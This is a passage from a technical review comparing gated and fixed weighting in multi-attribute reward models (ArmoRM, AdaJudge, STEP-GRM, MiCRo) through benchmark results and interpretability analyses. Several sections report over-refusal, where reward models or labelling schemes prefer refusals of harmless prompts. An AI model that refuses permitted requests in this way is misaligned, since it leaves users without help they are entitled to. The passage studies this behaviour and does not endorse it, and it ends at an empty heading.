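| Summary | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 67.4% | 34.8% | 64.3% |
| Weighted average | 69.5% | 38.7% | 65.1% |
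| All three with the gate | 70.8% | 43.7% | 66.0% |

The best evidence for the design is the five-point gain on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse response has the more elaborate style. The gain on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise the objectively correct answer, is three pairs out of 350. More importantly, the experiment didn't test equal weights for the three summaries, so some or all of the improvement could come from having three summaries instead of one, and not from the gate.

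The gate's learned weights vary by subject. They are higher for the weighted average on maths and code, and for the plain average on safety. Yet when Miao and colleagues used one summary at a time, the plain average scored worst on safety, at 77.0%, and the last token scored best, at 84.7%, though the gate gives the last token little weight on any subject. The scoring networks were trained alongside the gate, so a summary may be useful in the mixture without doing well alone. Still, a large weight here is a poor guide to which summary is best for a task.

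Like Shen and colleagues, Miao and colleagues discourage the gate from relying on a single score. Their penalty applies only when the weights become more concentrated than a set limit, so it doesn't constantly push them towards equality. AdaJudge gains flexibility in finding evidence but has no named attributes, so its weights can show where in a response the evidence lies, but not whether safety counted for more than helpfulness.

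### Choosing rules instead of weighting them

Written rules still give each attribute a name, and they allow much more detail than a single safety score. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least, such as "guards user privacy diligently". Most of these rules are irrelevant to any given pair of responses, so the researchers use only five at a time.

They first had Llama 3 70B say whether each response follows each rule, with "irrelevant" as a third option. The rating $\psi_i$ is the model's probability of "yes" minus its probability of "no", so it runs from −1 to 1. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_A$ and $y_B$, they select the set $S$ of five rules that maximises

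$$\sum_{i \in S} \Big( |\psi_i(x,y_A) - \psi_i(x,y_B)| + \gamma\, \text{sim}(x, u_i) \Big)$$

The first term is the maximum-discrepancy criterion, which favours rules on which the two responses differ most. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, favours rules whose text $u_i$ is similar in meaning to the prompt. Because the criterion needs 200 ratings per pair, Li and colleagues trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model to predict the five rules directly from the prompt and responses.

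Llama 3 then rates both responses on those five rules, and the response with the higher average is labelled as preferred. Li and colleagues labelled 1,000 pairs this way and used them to fine-tune an ordinary reward model. The rules are used only for labelling, so the finished model outputs a single score with no weights to inspect.

Maximum discrepancy provably selects the rules whose votes carry the most information about the true preference. The proof assumes that rules vote independently and that a rule is more likely to be right when the gap between the responses is larger. It depends mostly on the second assumption, which can fail.

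In one of the paper's own examples, a user asks the model to reply as Chandler, the sarcastic character from the sitcom *Friends*. One reply is cheerful and the other sarcastic. The three largest gaps between their scores are on rules about not being rude (1.76), avoiding judgemental language (1.61) and keeping a polite tone (1.47), so the cheerful reply wins, even though the user asked for sarcasm. These three rules are also closely related. A prompt-only gate could learn to give politeness little weight in role-play, whereas maximum discrepancy lets politeness decide the result because that is where the replies differ most.

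ArmoRM's training also gives more weight to attributes that separate the two responses, but only if the response people chose scores higher on them. Maximum discrepancy counts a gap in either direction, because it is meant for labelling pairs whose preferred response is still unknown.

Li and colleagues compared several ways of picking the rules by training a reward model on each set of labels. RewardBench's safety section has 740 pairs, including 136 prompts that a model should not answer and 250 harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous:

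| Rules used for labelling | All safety pairs | Should not answer | Should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 92.7% | 77.2% | 96.4% |
| The same five for every pair | 92.9% | 77.2% | 96.0% |
| Five at random for each pair | 93.3% | 79.9% | 95.4% |
| All 100 | 93.9% | 81.6% | 95.6% |
| Five that GPT-4 chose for each pair | 92.8% | 75.7% | 96.4% |
| Five by maximum discrepancy | 95.1% | 91.2% | 93.2% |

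Maximum discrepancy does best overall, but it makes the reward model more cautious. Compared with fixed rules, the model gets about 19 more pairs right where the prompt should not be answered, and 7 fewer where the prompt is harmless. The same thing happened when Li and colleagues relabelled 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Overall safety accuracy rose from 91.2% with the original human labels to 93.7%, but accuracy on harmless prompts fell from 94.0% to 89.6%.

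The overall advantage also depends on the settings. With $\gamma$ at 1 instead of 2, or with ten rules instead of five, accuracy was 93.9%, the same as using all 100 rules. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the benchmark they report, so part of the advantage may come from tuning. GPT-4's choices did no better than fixed rules, which is another reason for caution. Adapting the rules to each pair doesn't help by itself, and how they are chosen matters a great deal.

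### Criteria in words

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an evaluation before giving a verdict, and it needs no fixed list of attributes. *MatrixReward* (2026) has a language model write three to five criteria for each prompt and weight each from 1 to 3, where 3 marks a core requirement. The model does this in advance, using four ranked answers as a guide, and the same criteria and weights apply to all later responses. This is close to ArmoRM's design, which also scores competing responses with the same weights, but here anyone can read what each criterion means. Developers can also state their priorities directly. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes written guidance for different types of task. For one type, the guidance is to give high weight to a clear recommendation and lower weight to neat structure.

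STEP-GRM writes its criteria after seeing both responses, A and B. It decides which response is better on each criterion, or whether they tie, and then gives an overall verdict. The criteria have no numerical weights, and no formula connects the separate decisions to the verdict, so the model could find B better on every criterion and still choose A.

The model could also pick a winner first and then choose criteria that support it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch between verdicts and reasons by comparing models' critiques with those of human annotators. They found that typically 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a small model trained as a judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the comparisons, including those for its own critiques, and it may have counted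 some valid critiques as flawed because the annotators had raised different points. In a check on 49 examples, it agreed with the researchers' own labels 92% of the time.

Chen and colleagues found that training can make the mismatch worse. They began with a model that had learned to imitate a larger model's evaluations, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. On HelpSteer3, a more recent dataset in which annotators explain their preferences, they measured the accuracy of both the final verdicts and the decisions on single criteria:

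| Training | Final verdict | Single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Plus reward for a correct verdict | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Plus all of STEP-GRM's training signals | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Rewarding only the verdict improved the verdicts but made the reasons for them worse. ArmoRM's gate has a similar weakness, because its loss also depends only on which response wins. STEP-GRM addresses the problem with a second model that judges the responses on one criterion at a time, without access to the final verdict. STEP-GRM receives extra reward when its decision on a criterion matches the second model's. It is also trained to favour criteria like those in high-quality reference evaluations.

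STEP-GRM, with a backbone of 8 billion parameters, scored higher than ArmoRM on RM-Bench (75.7% to 67.7%) but lower on RewardBench (87.2% to 90.4%). The two models have different backbones and training data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of written criteria.

Written criteria are easier to understand than weights on 19 overlapping scores, and they can cover qualities that no dataset has graded. But ArmoRM multiplies its weights by the scores to get the reward, so the weights show exactly how the reward was computed, while a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. Written evaluations are also slow. ArmoRM scores a response in a single pass through the backbone, while STEP-GRM may write up to 2,048 tokens to compare two responses, and it picks a winner without scoring either one.

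## Gated and fixed weighting compared on preference accuracy

The most direct test of a gate is to build a reward model with and without it, using a single set of weights for every prompt in the version without, and see which version ranks more preference pairs correctly. Wang and colleagues did this for ArmoRM in the November 2024 version of their paper. Both variants used the same backbone, 19 heads and verbosity correction, and both learned their weights from preference pairs. On RewardBench, the gated variant scored 89.0 and the fixed one 84.9.

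The gap is large, given that gated and fixed weighting use the same attribute scores. But it comes from a single experiment, and one category of the benchmark accounts for most of it.

### What the benchmark contains

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, sorted their pairs into five categories:

| Category | Pairs | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | a thorough answer, usually from a strong model | a clearly weaker answer |
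| Chat Hard | 456 | an answer that follows the instruction | usually a polished answer that misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | a refusal of a harmful request, or an answer to a harmless one that sounds harmful | the opposite behaviour |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | correct code or a correct maths solution | code or a solution with an error |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | usually the response people chose in an older dataset | the other response |

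Lambert and colleagues wanted each label in the first four categories to have a reason that a person could verify, such as a bug or a wrong fact. These categories therefore test whether a reward model finds the better response more than whether it predicts people's tastes. Prior Sets is closer to a test of human preference, but its labels are noisy, so it counts half as much as each of the others in the overall score. Maths and code have equal weight in Reasoning, although it has 447 maths pairs and 984 code pairs.

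The table gives the results for both variants of ArmoRM and for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied their backbone. The last column shows how much each category adds to the gate's lead in the overall score.

| Category | Bradley-Terry | Fixed weights | Gate | Gate minus fixed | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 | +14.5 | +3.2 |
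| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 | +4.8 | +1.1 |
| Prior Sets | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 | +4.1 | |

ArmoRM beats the original Bradley-Terry model by 5.4 points. Attribute heads with fixed weights account for 1.3 of those points, and the gate adds the other 4.1.

It makes sense that fixed weights add so little, because a fixed weighted sum of linear heads is itself a linear head, with one list of 4,096 coefficients. The Bradley-Terry model also applies one such list to the same features. Using 19 attributes with fixed weights therefore only produces a different list, which does better than the Bradley-Terry model's on Reasoning and Safety and worse on Chat Hard. The gate can use a different list for each prompt, which a single linear head cannot do.

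### Where the gate helps

About four fifths of the gate's lead comes from Chat Hard. Of its 456 pairs, 319 come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test set designed to fool language models that act as judges. In many of these pairs, the two responses are similar in style, but one answers a slightly different question. ArmoRM gets 93% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs right, and 66% to 77% in the four adversarial subsets. Those adversarial scores were still unusually good in 2024. RLHFlow's pairwise preference model, trained from the same Llama-3 8B without attributes or a gate, reached 94.7% on Reasoning but only 65.8% on Chat Hard.

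Wang and colleagues conclude that weights that depend on the prompt are particularly effective in complex and nuanced cases. Perhaps the gate gives more weight to the instruction-following heads when an instruction is precise, so that polish counts for less. Or the gate might have shifted weight from polish to instruction-following on nearly every prompt. That could raise accuracy on Chat Hard and lower it somewhat on Chat, where the better response is usually also the more polished one, and the results show both changes. In that case, a different set of fixed weights might have achieved part of the gain. The gate's average weights for each category would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

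The gate is slightly less accurate than fixed weights on Chat, and the difference is probably not due to chance. Fixed weights got 2 of the 358 pairs wrong, and the gate got 11 wrong. If the two variants were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur at most about 2% of the time.

Safety was the main argument for a gate, yet accuracy on safety pairs rose by only two points, or about 15 pairs. This may be partly because most safety pairs are too easy to need a special weight. They typically contrast a plain refusal with plainly harmful text. Nadaf found that even an equal average of ArmoRM's heads separates safety pairs by about five times as much as correctness pairs. A heavy safety weight matters most when a harmful answer is so helpful that it would otherwise win, and the benchmark may contain few such pairs.

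The Safety scores also give refusals too much weight. XSTest, one of the sources for this category, supplies 154 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones, but Lambert and colleagues' Safety averages match their own subset results only if these two numbers are swapped. With the correct sizes, ArmoRM's score falls from 92.2 to 90.5, a drop nearly as large as the gate's whole gain on Safety. Wang and colleagues don't break down the fixed-weight score by subset, so readers can't correct it from the published figures. If the gate gained mainly by preferring refusals more often, the correct weighting would shrink or even reverse its lead.

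ArmoRM still makes two kinds of safety error. It ranks the refusal first on every XSTest prompt that a model should refuse, but it also prefers a refusal on 32 of the 250 harmless ones. On 136 questions from Do-Not-Answer, which a model shouldn't answer, it prefers the harmful response 28 times. A gate that reliably recognised risk should reduce both kinds of error, but the overall Safety score can't show whether this one did.

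### No gain on people's own choices

The gate scored a point lower than fixed weights on Prior Sets. This result fits poorly with the claim that prompt-dependent weights predict human preferences better, because the gate had learned from people's choices on very similar prompts. Two of the four datasets in this category are the test sets of HH-RLHF and SHP, and the training sets of those datasets supplied about a quarter of the gate's pairs.

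The one-point deficit means little. Prior Sets is an unweighted average of four datasets, and the smallest has only 221 pairs, so nine extra errors there would lower the category score by a point. Room for improvement is also limited, because annotators often disagree. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for this kind of data at 60–70% accuracy. ArmoRM's 74.3 is above that range because the average includes an easier set of pairs on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the gate helps identify responses that miss an instruction or contain an error, but no evidence that it helps predict ordinary preferences between two acceptable answers.

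### How far to trust the comparison

Wang and colleagues report no error bars and apparently trained each variant once, but chance is still unlikely to explain the overall result. On Chat Hard, the gated variant ranked 350 pairs correctly and the fixed-weight variant ranked 284 correctly. Even if the variants differed on as many pairs as those totals allow, the lead of 66 would be about four standard errors.

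Random variation between training runs is a separate source of error, and *RewardBench 2* gives a rough idea of its size. For that paper, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models to study what affects their accuracy. Among the models with detailed results, two pairs have the same listed settings, and the scores within these pairs differ by 0.1 and 0.3 points on the original RewardBench. A gate might vary more or less than a whole reward model, but it would have to vary far more to produce a gap of 4.1 points.

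A greater worry is whether the fixed weights were as good as they could be. Wang and colleagues say they learned them in the same setup as the gate but give no details. If that setup included the gate's softmax, its division by 10 and its learning rate, the fixed weights could hardly have moved. Like $\beta$, each of the 19 trained numbers could change by about 5 at most, or 0.5 after the division. No attribute could then end up with more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, or more than about 13% of the total, so the experiment would have compared the gate with something close to an equal average. This limit doesn't apply to the gate, because small changes in its many parameters add up to large changes in its outputs. Without the division by 10, the limit on the fixed weights practically disappears.

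A developer could test where the gate's advantage comes from with little computation by averaging the trained gate's weights over all the training prompts, using that average for every prompt, and running RewardBench again. If the score stayed near 89, the advantage would come mostly from better weights overall, whereas a fall back to about 85 would mean it came from varying the weights between prompts.

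The gate also has about 6.3 million parameters, while the fixed weighting has 19. Those parameters can only set the 19 weights for each prompt and can't change any attribute score, which limits the advantage they give the gate. The experiment doesn't show how much of that flexibility the gate needs. Five sets of weights, for chat, safety, maths, code and everything else, would take 95 numbers and might achieve most of the gain. They would also be much easier to inspect than a network that gives every prompt its own weights.

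### Overlap with the maths pairs

The gate's training data includes 80,000 pairs from PRM-Phase-2, and RewardBench's maths pairs come from PRM800K. The two papers cite the same source for both datasets, Lightman and colleagues' 2023 release of maths solutions with a label for each step. Each maths pair in RewardBench consists of a reference answer and an incorrect solution by a language model.

A shared source doesn't prove that the same problems appear in both. If some do, the gate was trained on them about ten times. Even if none do, it was trained on thousands of closely related problems, from which it could learn weights for maths. The fixed-weight variant was trained on the same data, but it couldn't adjust its weights for maths without changing them for everything else. The shared source therefore probably favours the gate.

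However, it can explain only part of the result. Reasoning contributes 1.1 points to the gate's overall lead, so the lead would still be 3.0 if the two variants had tied on the whole category. Half of the Reasoning score comes from code, which is unrelated to PRM800K. Lambert and colleagues mention another possible problem in that the format of the reasoning pairs may give away the answer. In the maths pairs, for example, a reward model might learn to recognise the style of a reference solution instead of checking the steps. A gate could exploit this cue on maths prompts alone by favouring the heads that respond to that style.

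The experiment used one backbone with 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues list not testing larger models as a limitation. A stronger backbone should produce less noisy attribute scores, which might leave the gate less to correct. It might also give the gate a better description of the prompt, so scale could make gating either more or less useful.

### Comparisons between different models

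QRM, the model that predicts a distribution for each attribute, scored 91.2 on RewardBench, according to Dorka, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM. These figures leave out Prior Sets, which Dorka considered flawed, and that is why ArmoRM's score is higher here than the 89.0 above. Dorka's results table isn't consistent about this. The scores for QRM, ArmoRM and the largest model average four categories, while the others average all five. Recalculating every score from the four categories gives a fairer comparison:

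| Model | Weighting | Score in Dorka's table | Four-category average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Nemotron-4 340B | fixed | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| QRM, Llama-3 8B | gate | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| ArmoRM, Llama-3 8B | gate | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3 70B | fixed | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| ArmoRM with fixed weights | fixed | not included | 86.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | none | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, Llama-3 8B | none | 83.6 | 84.7 |

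Leaving out Prior Sets reduces QRM's lead over the 70B HelpSteer2 model from 4.9 points to 2.4, and its lead over the Bradley-Terry model from 7.6 to 6.5. It widens the gap between ArmoRM's two variants from 4.1 to 4.7.

The difference of 0.4 between QRM and ArmoRM doesn't show whether gates help, since both models have one. It is also barely larger than the difference between Malik and colleagues' repeated runs, so it is too small to mean much. QRM gained eight pairs on Chat Hard and 0.7 points on Reasoning, but lost 1.1 points on Safety. Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting annotations better, but QRM also used different training settings for both the heads and the gate.

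The HelpSteer2 models are relevant to this comparison because they use fixed weights and no gate. The largest beats both gated models overall and reaches 87.1% on Chat Hard, ten points above ArmoRM, but it has more than 40 times as many parameters. The 70B model scores below ArmoRM overall but above it on Chat Hard (80.3%) and slightly above it on Safety (92.8%). HelpSteer2 has no safety attribute, so a reward model can evidently do well on the Safety category without explicitly weighting safety.

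Neither result shows that fixed weights are better, because HelpSteer2 trained the whole backbone on better grades and chose its weights using RewardBench prompts, which gave it an advantage on that benchmark. The comparison does suggest that a gate is one of several ways to do well on Chat Hard. A gate also takes very little compute to train, which helps a developer who can't afford a larger model. Ten minutes of training on one graphics card brought an 8B model within about a point of a 340B model's average.

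### Later benchmarks

RewardBench was the only general benchmark for reward models when Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM, and developers soon began optimizing for it. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions agree less closely for other developers' models than for models they trained themselves. They take this as a sign that some developers had tuned their models to the old version. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse results when developers used the reward models to train language models.

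This casts more doubt on leaderboard positions than on ArmoRM's ablation, which compares two variants of one model. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, scores on the two versions correlated at 0.97, but some of those models were deliberately bad, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Running both ArmoRM variants on a newer benchmark would give better evidence than any correlation.

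RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. A reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%, and most of the prompts are questions from real users that hadn't appeared in earlier benchmarks. It has six categories: factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), maths, safety, focus (whether the response stays on the question) and ties. The ties category uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that a model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

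Malik and colleagues' list of the top models doesn't include ArmoRM or the original QRM, but it does include a later QRM built on Gemma 2, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google. Here it is beside two single-score models from the Skywork series:

| Category | QRM, Gemma 2 27B | Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 78.5 | 73.7 | 84.6 |
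| Precise instructions | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.3 |
| Maths | 70.0 | 70.5 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 95.8 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Focus | 95.4 | 93.2 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 83.2 | 82.6 | 81.2 |
| Average | 76.7 | 75.8 | 84.1 |

QRM scores 0.9 points higher than the single-score model of the same size, mostly because of factual accuracy. This lead can't be credited to attribute heads or a gate, because the choice of base model and training data can change scores by much more. When Malik and colleagues trained different versions of Llama 3.1 8B as reward models on the same data, the average ranged from 64.9 to 72.8. A model based on Qwen 2.5 7B averaged about 64 when they trained it on either of two preference datasets alone, and 73.3 when they combined them.

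The newer Skywork model beats QRM by 7.4 points, with less than a third of the parameters and no attribute scores to weight. Its biggest lead is on precise instructions, where QRM gets just over a third right. Reweighting probably can't fix that, because giving more weight to instruction-following doesn't help much if no head detects, for example, whether a response avoids the letter "u".

Hong and colleagues found that ArmoRM scored 2.5 points below an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models favor content over style. The two models differ in more than the gate, so the gate may not have caused the lower score. Still, the result shows that a strong score on Chat Hard, which also contains polished but wrong responses, doesn't guarantee a strong score on a similar test.

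*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes QRM, but its benchmark can't be used to compare gated and fixed weighting because it never uses the heads or the gate. It freezes each reward model and trains a small classifier on the final hidden state to predict six qualities, including harmlessness and correctness. On the easier version, a QRM based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 77.9% and ArmoRM's Bradley-Terry backbone averaged 76.4%. ArmoRM keeps that backbone unchanged, so it would produce exactly the same features and, in principle, get the same score.

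### Newer tests of a gate against fixed weights

Shen and colleagues' comparison of a gate with fixed weights in MiCRo is the closest thing to a repeat of the ArmoRM experiment, and the gate led by only two to four points. The test conditions favoured the gate because the input described the attribute or criterion that decided each pair. Inferring what people would value from an ordinary prompt is harder, so MiCRo's small gain makes ArmoRM's 14.5-point gain on Chat Hard look more exceptional.

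Miao and colleagues didn't test a version of AdaJudge with equal weights, so their results can't separate the benefit of the gate from the benefit of having several scores. This matters because researchers found in 2026 that reward models with several heads could gain accuracy while their gates' weights barely changed from prompt to prompt.

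## Whether the learned weights follow sensible priorities

Wang, Xiong and colleagues intended ArmoRM's gate to prioritize safety on risky prompts, but preference accuracy can't show whether it does. A large weight doesn't always mean that an attribute has much effect on the reward, so the natural check, reading the weights, can mislead.

### What a weight means

A weight affects a comparison only through the attribute's contribution, which is its effective coefficient times the difference between the two responses' scores. Here is an invented comparison between a refusal and a harmful answer, without a verbosity correction:

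| Attribute | Coefficient | Refusal's lead | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | +0.02 | +0.010 |
| Helpfulness | 0.35 | −0.30 | −0.105 |
| Safety | 0.15 | +0.80 | +0.120 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +0.025 |

Coherence has the largest weight and safety the smallest, but safety contributes twelve times as much as coherence and decides the result. If the request were harmless and the refusal led by only 0.05 on safety, safety would contribute less than 0.01 and the helpful answer would win by about 0.09. The same three weights can therefore make safety decisive on one prompt and helpfulness decisive on another, without a gate.

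Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several merits, dealt with this problem long before reward models existed. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, quote a test that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa proposed in 1976. In the test, you imagine an option that is as bad as possible on every attribute and decide which attributes you would most like to raise from worst to best. Your answer depends on how far apart worst and best are. Parnell and Trainor consider it poorly defined to ask only how important an attribute is, because that leaves out the range.

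Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the example of a car buyer who assigns a weight of 0.7 to price and 0.1 each to fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the buyer rescales each attribute so that the worst of the three cars gets 0 and the best gets 10, the cheapest car beats the most expensive one by 7.0 to 3.0, even though the most expensive car costs only $200 more and is the best on every other attribute. Adjusting the weights for the narrow range of prices reduces price's weight to 0.18, and the most expensive car then wins by 8.2 to 1.8.

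People tend to adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes, as subjects did in the experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993). Monat puts those subjects' average adjustment at 0.34 on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Fischer (1995) found that weights didn't respond to the range at all when people stated importance directly. Someone who reads a gate's 19 weights as a list of priorities is likely to overlook the attributes' ranges in the same way.

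Monat's remedy is to set the ends of each scale at what the decision-maker considers very bad and very good, regardless of the options available, and then use plain importance weights. ArmoRM's scales are roughly like this, since 0 and 1 are the ends of a grading scale, not the worst and best responses available. The ratio of two weights therefore shows how much a change in one score counts relative to an equal change in the other. But each head's predictions cover only part of its scale, and some cover much less than others, so the weights alone don't show which attributes decide comparisons.

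During training, a softmax gate tends to favour heads that separate responses widely. A large weight could therefore result from a wide spread in a head's scores or compensate for a narrow one. Distinguishing the two requires the scores as well as the weights.

### Published weights for a single prompt

ArmoRM's documentation gives only the three effective coefficients mentioned earlier, all for the request for synonyms for "beautiful": 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction-following. The other 16 are all smaller than 0.079 in magnitude. The coefficient for code complexity is two and a half times the one for instruction-following, which looks like a bad priority for a prompt that has nothing to do with code.

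Giving code complexity more weight than verbosity may not be a problem for a request for synonyms, because the effect also depends on the code-complexity scores, which the documentation doesn't give. If a bare list of synonyms and a longer, numbered list differ by 0.02 in code complexity, that attribute contributes only 0.004, while a verbosity difference of 0.2 contributes 0.022. If their code-complexity scores also differ by 0.2, that attribute contributes 0.040 and outweighs verbosity. The code-complexity head was trained on CodeUltraFeedback, which contains only coding tasks, so there is little basis for guessing how much its scores vary between lists of synonyms.

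The large coefficient might be useful, since a head trained to judge whether code is needlessly complicated may also respond to needless complication in prose. It might equally be a side effect of training on other prompts, since very few of the gate's training pairs involve one-line vocabulary questions. One prompt isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and because this one is harmless, it provides no evidence about safety on risky prompts.

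Wang, Xiong and colleagues do not publish weights by prompt type, but the weights would be easy to compute. The model is public, and a short script in its documentation calculates all 19 effective coefficients for any prompt.

Two later studies examine ArmoRM or its backbone without measuring the gate. Nadaf measured how early in the network the difference between two responses appears, using the plain average of ArmoRM's 19 heads. Half of the final difference was in place about 90% of the way through Skywork-Reward's layers, but 64–78% of the way through ArmoRM's, with more variation between pairs. The gate can't have caused this pattern, because the calculation leaves it out, although Nadaf considers the pattern typical of a model with several heads and a gate.

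Nadaf also tested whether contributions to the reward can be trusted to show how much each component affects it. Nadaf split the reward into contributions from 64 internal components, then replaced each component's output with its output on the other response in the pair and measured how much the reward changed. In ArmoRM, the sizes of the contributions and of these effects had an average rank correlation of −0.03, so a component's contribution did not predict its effect. The test used only three pairs, but the mismatch is plausible because later layers can compensate for a change in an earlier one.

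ArmoRM applies no further layers after the final weighted sum, so subtracting the safety head's contribution from the reward difference between two responses gives exactly the difference ArmoRM would produce without that head. The contributions therefore reliably show which attribute decided a comparison, though they don't explain why the safety head gave a response its score.

In the tests by Huo and colleagues, a classifier using the backbone's features identified harmless responses with 83.2% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary Llama-3 8B chat model. For correctness, the figures were 69.8% and 61.8%. The features therefore contain a usable safety signal, but the gate may still give that signal almost no weight.

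### Gates that treat every prompt alike

The most thorough study of learned weights concerns models like MiCRo, whose heads have no names. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) changed only the training loss and kept the backbone, heads, gate and training data the same, so they could attribute differences in the weights to the loss.

They used routing entropy to measure how evenly a gate spreads its weight. For weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$, it is

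$$\frac{H(w)}{\log K}, \qquad H(w) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log w_k$$

The normalized entropy of the weights is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when one head has all the weight. With five heads, weights of 0.23, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.17 give 0.996. If two of the heads have weights of 0.93 and 0.07 and the rest have zero, the result is 0.16.

For their main test, Wang, Mu and colleagues trained models with five heads on SHP, a set of preference pairs from Reddit. They grouped its forums into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) but didn't show the categories to the models. With the ordinary loss, which they call conventional training, the gate's average routing entropy was 0.996, and the gate gave each head about a fifth of the weight on prompts as different as electron shells and garlic.

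This conventional model was more accurate than a reward model with a single score, at 72.9% against 70.7%. But five linear heads with nearly equal weights amount to roughly one linear head, so most of the gain probably came from how training fitted the heads, not from adapting the weights to the prompt. Higher accuracy than an ungated model therefore doesn't show that a gated model has learned any priorities. The gain may also be unstable, since a separate single run of the conventional model reached only 70.7%.

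The figure of 0.996 shows that training on preference data alone does not necessarily make a gate distinguish between prompts, even when they differ as much as legal advice and comic-book lore. The figure was not measured on ArmoRM, whose heads are not trained alongside its gate and whose coefficients for the "beautiful" prompt are clearly unequal.

### Three penalties that separate the heads

Wang, Mu and colleagues then added three penalties to the loss and called the result a sparse model:

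$$L = L_{\text{mix}} + 0.5\,\frac{H(w(x))}{\log K} - 0.5\,\frac{H(\bar{w})}{\log K} + 2\,\overline{\text{corr}(\Delta_i, \Delta_j)^2}$$

Here $L_{\text{mix}}$ is MiCRo's mixture loss without its penalty towards equal weights. The first added term, the sparsity penalty, is the routing entropy for each prompt, so minimising it pushes the gate to rely on few heads at a time. The simplest way to minimise it would be to use the same head for every prompt. The balance penalty prevents this by rewarding high entropy in $\bar{w}$, the average weights over a batch of prompts. The diversity penalty is the average squared correlation between the heads' values of $\Delta_k$, the difference between head $k$'s scores for two responses, so it discourages heads that score every pair the same way.

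These are the results on SHP, averaged over three runs:

| | Single score | Conventional | MiCRo | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | 70.7% | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Routing entropy | – | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.157 |
| Correlation between heads | – | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Share of categories found | – | 67% | 42% | 100% |
| Expert purity | – | 60.8% | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Advantage on own category | – | −0.4 | 0.2 | 5.6 |

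The researchers labelled each head with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts where it had the most weight. Expert purity is the share of the head's top 50 test prompts in that category. Academic prompts make up 41% of the test set, so a head labelled academic would have a purity of about 41% by chance. The last row is a head's accuracy on its own category minus the average accuracy of all the heads on that category, in percentage points.

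The sparse gate's weights are easy to interpret. The gate put 0.97 on an academic head for the question about electron shells and 0.99 on the professional head for a dispute with neighbours over noise. For a question about whether chopped garlic undergoes a chemical reaction, it put 0.88 on the cooking head and 0.12 on an academic one.

Sparse weights aren't necessarily meaningful. In a single run with the sparsity and balance penalties but no diversity penalty, routing entropy was only 0.087, so the gate put most of the weight on one head for each prompt. But the heads were nearly interchangeable. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.78, purity was 43%, and heads did no better than average on their own categories. With the sparsity penalty but no balance penalty, the gate gave all the weight to the same head on every prompt.

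The full set of penalties lowered accuracy by 2.7 points compared with the conventional model. Wang, Mu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to academic and professional prompts, where the gate often fails to favour the most accurate head. The gate had learned to match heads to topics sensibly, but using those weights made the rankings worse. In one run, the head with the most weight on academic prompts, 36% on average, judged 65.8% of those pairs correctly, while the head labelled fiction judged 69.5% correctly but got only 24% of the weight.

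### Turning a head up

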